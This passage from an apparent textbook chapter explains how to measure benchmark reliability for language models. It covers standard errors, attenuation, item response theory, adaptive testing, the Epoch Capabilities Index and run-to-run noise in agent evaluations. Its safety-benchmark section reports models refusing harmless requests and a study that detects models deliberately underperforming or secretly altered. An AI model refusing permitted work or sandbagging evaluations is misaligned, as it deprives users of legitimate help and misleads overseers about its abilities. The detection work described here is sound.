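A reliability has no units, but it can be converted into points. Error makes up a share 1 − *ρ* of the variance in scores, so the standard error of measurement is

$$SEM = SD \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the reliability is 0.89, as in the example above. The standard error of each model's score is then 10 × √0.11, or about 3.3 points. The difference between two models' scores includes the error in each, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 4.7 points. The scores must differ by at least 1.96 times that, or about 9 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

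When the reliability comes from alpha, this calculation already includes the precision gained by comparing models on the same items, because √2 times the standard error of measurement equals the root mean square of the paired standard errors over all pairs of models. The 9-point threshold is therefore a typical value, and a paired comparison gives a more accurate threshold for two particular models.

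A test is also not equally precise for every model. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examines the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Ability estimates from this subset are most precise at the ability level of most of the models tested, and much less precise at the higher levels reached by only the two or three strongest models.

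### Restriction of range

Now suppose that an evaluator gives the same benchmark only to top models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the error is still 3.3 points, reliability falls to

$$\rho = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 3.33^2} = \frac{4}{15.1} = 0.26$$

Two halves of the test would correlate at only 0.15 in this group. But the test could still distinguish two models if their scores differed by about 9 points, the same as before. Raising the reliability back to 0.89 would take about 22 times as many items.

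In tests of people, too, reliability depends on the group tested. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) cites reliability estimates from 0.41 to 0.86 for one self-esteem questionnaire across 34 samples.

Conversely, adding a few very weak models to the group widens the range of scores and raises the coefficient without making the benchmark any better at separating the top models.

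### Copies, saturated items and shared conditions

Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered versions of the same model, which can raise or lower the coefficient depending on where they rank. In the matrix of three models, adding two copies of C, which ranks last, raises KR-20 from 0.54 to 0.69, while adding two copies of B, which ranks in the middle, lowers it to 0.31. Copies also make the sample look larger than it is. The eight models in *The Metacognitive Probe* come from only about five training lineages. To avoid this problem, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) averages 14 related models into seven families before testing a correlation.

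Duplicating items raises the coefficient. If each of the five items appeared twice, KR-20 would rise from 0.54 to 0.79, though the second copy adds no information. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models gave identical ratings for "fair" and "just" in every trial, so a scale made of these two items had an alpha of exactly 1. Asking several questions about one passage also raises the coefficient, but by less, and evaluators can avoid this by keeping those questions in the same half.

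A saturated item, which every model passes, contributes nothing to the differences between totals. If all items are saturated, alpha is undefined, because its formula divides by the variance of the totals, which is zero. This happened in the Bayesian hypocrisy study when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the top rating on every item in all 210 trials of one condition.

The most important limitation is that both halves usually share one prompt format and one grader. If a model's answers suit that format, or the grader rewards its style, the model gains points on both halves, and the coefficient counts this advantage as part of the true score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that omega, a coefficient closely related to alpha, stayed high in most settings, including several where changing the prompt made a large difference. KR-20 also cannot detect a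 judge's mistakes. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, it was nearly the same for a judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free verdicts (0.5231).

### Split-half results on five benchmarks

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the split-half method to five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using data on more than 3,000 models. They randomly split each benchmark's items in half ten times and ranked the models on each half, once by accuracy and once by an ability estimate from item response theory, which gives more weight to items that separate models well. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. These correlations are for half-length tests, so the last column gives full-length values estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula, which is approximate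 here.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, half against half | Ability, half against half | Accuracy, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| ARC | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| HellaSwag | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Ability rankings were more stable than accuracy rankings on every benchmark. The gain was largest on WinoGrande, probably because its questions have only two answer choices, so lucky guesses add a lot of noise to accuracy.

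All the correlations are high, but the choice of models and items favoured high values. The models ranged from near-random to highly capable, and the researchers had removed items that nearly all models passed or that were barely related to the total score. High correlations also leave room for large changes in rank on a list this long. For 3,000 models, a correlation of 0.994 means that a model's ranks on the two halves typically differ by about 95 places, and a correlation of 0.943 means they differ by about 290.

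### Screens and composite quality scores

Some researchers check rankings without calculating a reliability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered unreliable. Four of these failed a saturation test, which required a gap between the best and the median model of at least 5% of the possible score range. This threshold is the same however many items a benchmark has. The sample of the mathematics benchmark MATH contained only 30 items, so a 5% gap is one and a half items.

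The other four failed a comparison with HELM, an earlier large-scale evaluation that shared 14 benchmarks and three models with the new one. On these four, the two evaluations ranked the three models differently, and their scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the ten other shared benchmarks. The answer format caused the disagreement. For example, bAbI's instructions limited replies to a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 items had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models failed all 52.

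A split-half test could easily have missed this problem, because a model that mishandles the answer format loses points on both halves. The comparison with HELM revealed it because the prompts differed. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six, and agreement in such a comparison is weak evidence of reliability.

Other researchers combine several signs of quality into one score. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rated 15 benchmarks using 11 models. Agreement with other benchmarks in the same field counts for 30% of the score. Another 40% depends on how rarely a smaller model passes an item that a larger one from the same family fails. The remaining 30% is a discriminability score,

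$$DS = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{q}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\bar{s}$ are the standard deviation and mean of the models' scores and *q* is the share of model pairs more than two points apart.

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, received the highest overall rating, 0.79. Its discriminability was 0.74, against 0.16 for MATH-500. But the discriminability formula divides by the mean, which favours tests with low scores, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a one-problem difference counts as meaningful. Despite its higher rating, AIME has an estimated reliability of about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for MATH-500, when the error variance is estimated from the number of problems and subtracted from the variance of the published scores.

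Qian and colleagues also report bootstrap intervals. The interval for AIME's discriminability is 0.54 to 1.19. OmniMath has thousands of problems, but its interval is almost as wide, at 0.58 to 1.16, so the width is probably due mainly to the small number of models. The number of items has more effect on the precision of the comparison between larger and smaller models, where the interval is 0.83 to 1.00 for AIME but 0.80 to 0.81 for DROP, which has far more items.

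*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) has a similar weakness, so neither composite can replace a standard error. It rates 158 benchmarks from the published scores of 117 models, partly by the share of model pairs whose gap exceeds 2% of the observed score range. HumanEval scored 100% on this measure, based on four models. Its threshold was less than half a point, and each of its 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so a difference of one problem was enough to exceed it.

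### Correlations between benchmarks

Low reliability also hides relationships between benchmarks. If $r^*$ is the correlation between the true scores on two benchmarks, the expected correlation between the measured scores is approximately

$$r_{obs} = r^*\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Suppose the true scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.9. If both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.89, the measured scores will correlate at about 0.80. Among top models, where both reliabilities are 0.26, the measured scores will correlate at only about 0.24, and the benchmarks will seem to measure different things. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that even a perfect predictor cannot be expected to correlate with a noisy score above the square root of that score's reliability. For a reliability of 0.26, that limit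 is 0.51.

Better scoring may reveal a relationship between test sections that accuracy scores obscure. Li and colleagues found that model rankings on the college and high-school chemistry sections of MMLU correlated at 0.439 when based on accuracy and at 0.904 when based on ability. Less noise could explain part of this increase, but the two methods also weight the items differently.

Researchers can use the formula to judge whether noise alone explains a weak correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how adding irrelevant text changed eight models' accuracy on individual questions, and found almost no correlation between models. To check the measurements, the researchers split the repeated trials, rather than the items, into halves. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, split-half reliability was at least 0.75 for every model. At that reliability, a true correlation of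 0.30 would have been measured as at least 0.22, so the added text did affect the models on different questions.

Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904, rearranges the formula to divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$. The result depends heavily on the estimated reliabilities. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares people's questionnaire answers with those of models, underestimated alphas for short subscales inflated the corrected human correlations.

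Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real?* that the correction can fail badly. They studied two measures of how difficult training images are for a model, using CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. They averaged each measure over two training runs, then correlated the two measures across the roughly 500 images in each class. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them produced impossible correlations, beyond 1 or −1, in 70 of the 100 classes, the largest being about 24,000.

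Using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this problem. Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1 makes the error finite, but it can still be large. In simulations with 50 units, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the mean squared error was 0.52 with this method and 0.12 with no correction.

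The correction for attenuation also assumes that the two measures have independent errors. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28, and in a simulation an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Benchmarks that share a grading method may have the same problem. Desai and colleagues could predict the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings better from whether both used an AI judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same concept. The correction would magnify any such shared error.

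Li and Ni propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. With 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units, 87% of cases did not meet the condition for correction. When researchers compare two benchmarks, each model is one unit, so most comparisons have closer to 50 units than to 500.

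## Item response theory

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, even one that weak models pass almost as often as strong ones. It also makes models hard to compare when they answered different items. Item response theory addresses both problems by estimating each model's ability together with the properties of each item. In Li and colleagues' split-half tests, such ability estimates ranked models more consistently than accuracy did. The theory also gives a standard error for each level of ability, which explains why a benchmark can separate weak models well but strong ones badly.

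### From one parameter to four

The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each item one parameter, its difficulty *b*. A model with ability *θ* passes the item with probability

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The logistic function *σ* converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With one more unit of ability the chance is 73%, and with two it is 88%. If all models answer the same items, this version ranks them in the same order as accuracy does.

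The two-parameter version adds discrimination, *a*, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if the item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. Items with high discrimination therefore count for more in the ability estimate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows that if each item's score is multiplied by its discrimination, a model's estimated ability is the value at which its expected total equals its actual total. Difficulty doesn't enter these weights, so on a shared set of items, passing a hard one raises the estimate no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when models answer different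 items, because the same total implies more ability on a harder set.

On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model passes some items by luck. The three-parameter version adds a guessing floor, *c*:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

*σ* can now stand for the probability that the model can answer without guessing. Otherwise, it guesses and is correct with probability *c* (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). With four answer choices, *c* is about 0.25.

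The fourth parameter is a ceiling, *d*, which M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord examined in 1981:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

If *d* is 0.9, even the strongest models fail the item one time in ten. A low ceiling can be a sign that the answer key is wrong, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses item response models to look for such errors.

This table gives the chance of passing an item with difficulty 0 as each parameter is added:

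| Parameters | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Discrimination of 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Floor of 0.25 | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Ceiling of 0.9 | 26% | 58% | 89% |

At temperature zero, a model's answers hardly vary between runs, so *P* is best understood as the share of items with these parameters that a model of this ability would pass.

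### Fitting abilities and items together

The response matrix records only passes and failures, so the abilities and item parameters must both be estimated from it. The usual assumption is local independence, meaning that among models of equal ability, passing one item makes a model no more or less likely to pass another. The probability of the matrix is then a product with one factor per cell, *P* for each pass and 1 − *P* for each failure. Fitting means finding the abilities and item parameters that maximize this product.

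Takayama and Shimizu do this by alternating between models and items:

1. Choose rough starting values.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the ability that best fits each model's row.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination that best fit each item's column.
4. Reset the scale and repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

Step 4 is necessary because adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations. Researchers therefore fix the zero point and the unit, often by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the models tested.

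Another common method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over that curve to estimate the item parameters. Once an evaluator has the item parameters from either method, they can place a new model on the scale using its answers to only some of the items.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, errors in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and errors in the abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. Benchmarks typically have many items and few models, so the item parameters are usually estimated less accurately than the abilities. An item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite if every model above some ability passes the item and every model below it fails, which easily happens by chance when there are few models.

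### Precision and saturation

Fisher information measures how much an item contributes to the precision of an ability estimate. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. Consider a test of 100 equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1:

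| | Model passes half | Model passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Information per item | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Total information | 25 | 4.75 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Accuracy changes little with ability near the top of the scale, so a small standard error in accuracy doesn't make strong models easier to tell apart. The stronger model's accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the weaker model. A rival half a unit better than the weaker model would score 62% to its 50%, a lead of 1.7 standard errors. A rival half a unit better than the stronger model would score 96.9% to its 95%, a lead of only 0.7 standard errors. This is why a saturated benchmark can't separate strong models. Reducing the standard error of the stronger model's ability estimate to 0.20 would take 526 items of the same difficulty, or 100 items hard enough for the model to fail half of them.

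Guessing also reduces information. With a guessing floor of 0.25, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability contributes 0.15 units of information, compared with 0.25 without guessing, so a four-choice test needs about two thirds more items for the same precision. The standard error formula assumes the item parameters are known, so it understates the error when they are estimated from only a few models.

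A benchmark can have many items but lack any at the difficulty where two models differ. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, placed the items of 25 benchmarks on difficulty scales from 0 to 1 and found wide gaps in many of them. They prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty inside such a gap, no number of repeated runs can reliably reveal the improvement. Adding three rewritten items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The argument is in tension with the one-parameter item response model used to estimate the difficulties, which assumes that any gain in ability raises the chance of passing every item. The gaps matter most if real improvements are confined to narrower ranges of difficulty than that model allows.

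### Adaptive testing

Items near a model's ability level are the most informative, so an evaluator can choose items as the test proceeds. A computerised adaptive test gives the model the item that is most informative at its current ability estimate, updates the estimate after each response, and stops after a set number of items.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow six open language models through training. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 other language models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of the six. Each row below compares the method with a different earlier method for choosing a small set of items. Rank error is the average distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability. Curve movement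 is the total rise and fall of the score during training divided by its net change, so a steadily rising curve has a value of about 1.

| Items per benchmark | Rank error, earlier method | Rank error, adaptive | Curve movement, earlier method | Curve movement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| 460 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

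Adaptive testing made the curves much smoother in every comparison, but rank error hardly improved in the 143-item comparison, where the earlier method already used item response theory. This fits the analysis by Hofmann and colleagues, who attribute the better ranks to the ability scale and the smoother curves to adaptive selection. On MMLU, the method gave better ranks and smoother curves than random selection with fifty times as many items.

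These gains were observed in small open models during training, where ability changes a great deal and a fixed set of items soon becomes too easy or too hard. Adaptive testing also has a drawback for comparing two finished models. If they answer different items, a paired comparison is impossible, and errors in the estimated difficulties can bias the result towards one of them.

### A study of eight safety benchmarks

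*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC concerns harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers. Each model answered each item once at temperature zero. The researchers removed items without valid responses and items on which all models had the same result, leaving 5,067 of 5,255 items.

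They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. The case against the one-parameter model, which assumes equal discrimination, is less clear than these tests suggest, because the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured it on seven of the eight benchmarks. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only by one of two criteria, perhaps because its AI judge was lenient on some items.

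A check of the fit showed that some of the tenfold variation is noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models, rather than the items, into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up their discrimination in the second.

| Discrimination kept by the top 25 items | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
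| Without priors | 28% | 38% |
| With priors | 68% | 76% |

A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, and it pulls extreme estimates back towards them. The priors helped greatly, but the winner's curse applies to items as well as models, and the items that looked best still lost about a third of their discrimination on AdvBench and a quarter on HarmBench.

#### Three factors

A factor analysis of the 134 models with complete scores tested whether the eight benchmarks measure one kind of safety. This method looks for a few underlying qualities that can account for the correlations between abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

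The first factor, refusal strictness, links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures the same tendency in reverse. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at about −0.7. The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and barely correlates with the first. The third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

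At least two factors seem necessary, but the third is less certain, since two factors scored better on some of the criteria. The factors' names are also questionable, because Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, not truthfulness. The three groups exactly match how the benchmarks grade responses. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the first group, a classifier and a trained text-similarity measure grade the two in the second, and simple text matching grades the two in the third. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of shared grading on other benchmarks. Grading could therefore explain some of the grouping, but not why models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

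Because of that trade-off, averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one safety score makes their scores partly cancel out. A ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated with the full ranking at only 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it isn't a better measure of safety because it rewards models for refusing harmless requests.

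#### Short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this over 20 random splits. The error is the typical difference from the score on all the items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
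|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items carefully helped, but random items did nearly as well for contextual harm. Adaptive selection helped most on very short tests. With ten items, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An error of four to seven points is acceptable for tracking large changes during development, but too large for ranking models with similar scores. The study also used the fitted item response models to detect when a model deliberately underperformed or had been secretly changed.

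### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same mathematics can combine whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats each benchmark as if it were a single item:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its *α* to 1. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

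The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. An index value corresponds to a different expected score on each benchmark. For example, in the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an index of 142 and scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

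The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between the top models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an index of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval is about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It extends further upwards than downwards, probably because high scores rule out low capability more firmly than very high capability. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. If the intervals for those two models were similarly wide, a one-point lead is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 was better. But if both models were tested on the same benchmarks, the gap may be known more precisely than the separate intervals suggest.

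Combining benchmarks solves saturation, since harder benchmarks can separate models that score close to 100% on easier ones. But the fit Ho and colleagues describe uses ordinary least squares, which treats scores from 30 items and from 10,000 items as equally precise. They also think their estimates exaggerate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

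### More than one ability

In both the one- and two-parameter models, an AI model with higher ability has a better chance of answering every item correctly, but real AI models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that their equation predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

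Takayama and Shimizu looked for a single dominant ability within subjects of MMLU. In high-school psychology, one component accounted for 64% of the variance across items and was nearly 13 times as large as the next, compared with 26% and 1.7 times in abstract algebra. Nearly half of the algebra items had an estimated discrimination of zero, and they may have been too hard for the models to show any consistent pattern. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that algebra requires more kinds of ability.

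Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, measured individual strengths directly. Their method, the latent space item response model, places models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

$$P = \sigma\big(\theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert\big)$$

Here *z* and *w* are the positions of the model and the item. A model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would suggest. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

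Two of the models, a version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. A paired comparison gives a gap of 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.81. This gap is too small to show that either model is better overall, but they would suit different uses.

Many of the differences depended on which answer was correct. In a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another did the reverse. These results look more like a habit of giving the same answer than a special reasoning ability. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

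The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, rankings based on answer labels such as A or B correlated at 0.98 with rankings based on the full text of the options. Adjusting for the labels reduced the correlation to 0.88. Answer habits did not explain all the differences between models. In a test on 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of withheld responses even after the researchers had accounted for each model's results by task and correct answer.

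A dominant single factor can also be misleading. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in Open LLM Leaderboard scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. Such a factor can explain most of the variation between small and large models and still be of little use for comparing two models of the same size.

### Few models and related models

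Fitting tools developed for tests with thousands of people may not work with a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could be too slow on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 models were too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend simulating data from the fitted item response model and checking whether the same method recovers the parameter values used in the simulation.

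Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per item. They chose models with a wide range of abilities, and the item difficulties remained stable when they left out one model at a time. Their one-parameter model is also easier to fit because it has no discriminations to estimate. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated attempts reduce the noise in a model's results without adding independent models. If the 12 models share an unusual weakness, an item that exposes it will appear harder than it is for other models.

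Related models cause the same problem on a larger scale. Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data include 6,544 entries, many of them variants of the same few models. When they plotted ability against the average probability given to the correct answer, the points formed separate curved bands, one made up mainly of models derived from Mistral. The usual standard errors are calculated as if models were independent, so they will be too small for data like these.

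Recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether it was right, provides more information about each model. These fractional responses vary less than pass-or-fail results. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 with pass-or-fail results improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding 100 more pass-or-fail models. The simulations assumed that both kinds of response have the same average, but in the real data, the pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates for the 22 models that had both. Part of the reason is that a model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% usually gets full credit when it has to choose. The method also doesn't suit models that reason before answering, because they don't give a direct probability for each option.

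### When item parameters change

An item that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's. This is not a problem if the only reason is that the new models are more able, but the scale breaks down if the item has become easier relative to the others, for instance because its answer has entered the training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this item parameter drift and says the field has barely begun to deal with it.

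If the stored difficulties are all one unit too high for a new generation of models, the models' ability estimates will also be one unit too high, however many items they answer. Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to this error because they repeatedly use the most informative items. Designers of adaptive tests for people therefore limit how often each item appears.

Evaluators can re-estimate the item parameters as new models arrive, but this changes the scale used for earlier results. Epoch AI fits its index to all the data at once, so a model's value may change slightly even when nobody has retested it. Keeping the old parameters makes past and present values easier to compare, but only if those parameters still describe the items accurately.

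## Repeating the same test: seeds, temperature and agent runs

If an evaluator gives a model the same items twice, the two scores usually differ. This variation, called run noise, can be close to zero on a test of single function calls. When a model works as an agent and takes dozens of steps per task, run noise can be larger than the score differences that developers report as progress.

### Why identical inputs give different results

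A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and at temperatures above zero the software draws one at random. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Fixing it makes the draws repeatable, but only if the probabilities are the same each time.

A model's responses to the same prompt often differ between runs, even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch. This matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but that can happen many times in a long response. Once one token differs, the model calculates all the later probabilities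 from a different text.

Companies that host models can also change the system between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the version of each agent and the name of each model, but could not control the software build, load or routing behind the hosted models. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, recorded the fingerprint that one provider attaches to each response to identify the system configuration, and found 11 fingerprints for a single model. Runs with the same fingerprint differed at least as much as runs with different ones, so configuration changes were not the main cause of the noise in that study.

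Agent runs also depend on the computer the agent works on. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026), a study of web development, traced differences between runs to servers that had not finished starting, commands that hit a 60-second limit and folders that listed their files in a different order.

Small differences early in an attempt can decide its outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then, in one run, the model proposed to search for a particular class and looked in a single file, while in the other it proposed to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run failed because the model put its new code in the wrong place, and the second passed.

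### Flip rate, correlation and spread

The flip rate is the share of items on which two runs of the same model disagree. If the model passes item *i* with probability $q_i$, two runs disagree on it with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, so for *N* items the expected flip rate is

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i 2q_i(1-q_i)$$

The run variance per item is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is half the flip rate. If chance affects each item independently, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs is therefore

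$$SD_{run} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2N}}$$

Test-retest correlation can mean two things. Correlating the scores of many models between two runs estimates the reliability of the ranking, apart from item-sampling noise. Correlating one model's item results between two runs measures how consistently it passes the same items. For a model with accuracy *p*, the second correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{f}{2p(1-p)}$$

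*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The cases came from 16 programming scenarios, each in two versions, one with a neutral simulated user and one with a mildly rude one. Each case has formal checks, such as software tests, which the model passes or fails.

| Runs passed, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
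| Test cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Half of the cases had mixed results. Averaging the bottom row over all 32 cases gives a flip rate of 26%, and the correlation between runs is only 0.36. Yet the benchmark's overall quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The flip rate implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for the formal pass rate alone. The index varies less partly because it averages the pass rate with five scores from an AI judge, so the pass rate makes up only a sixth of it.

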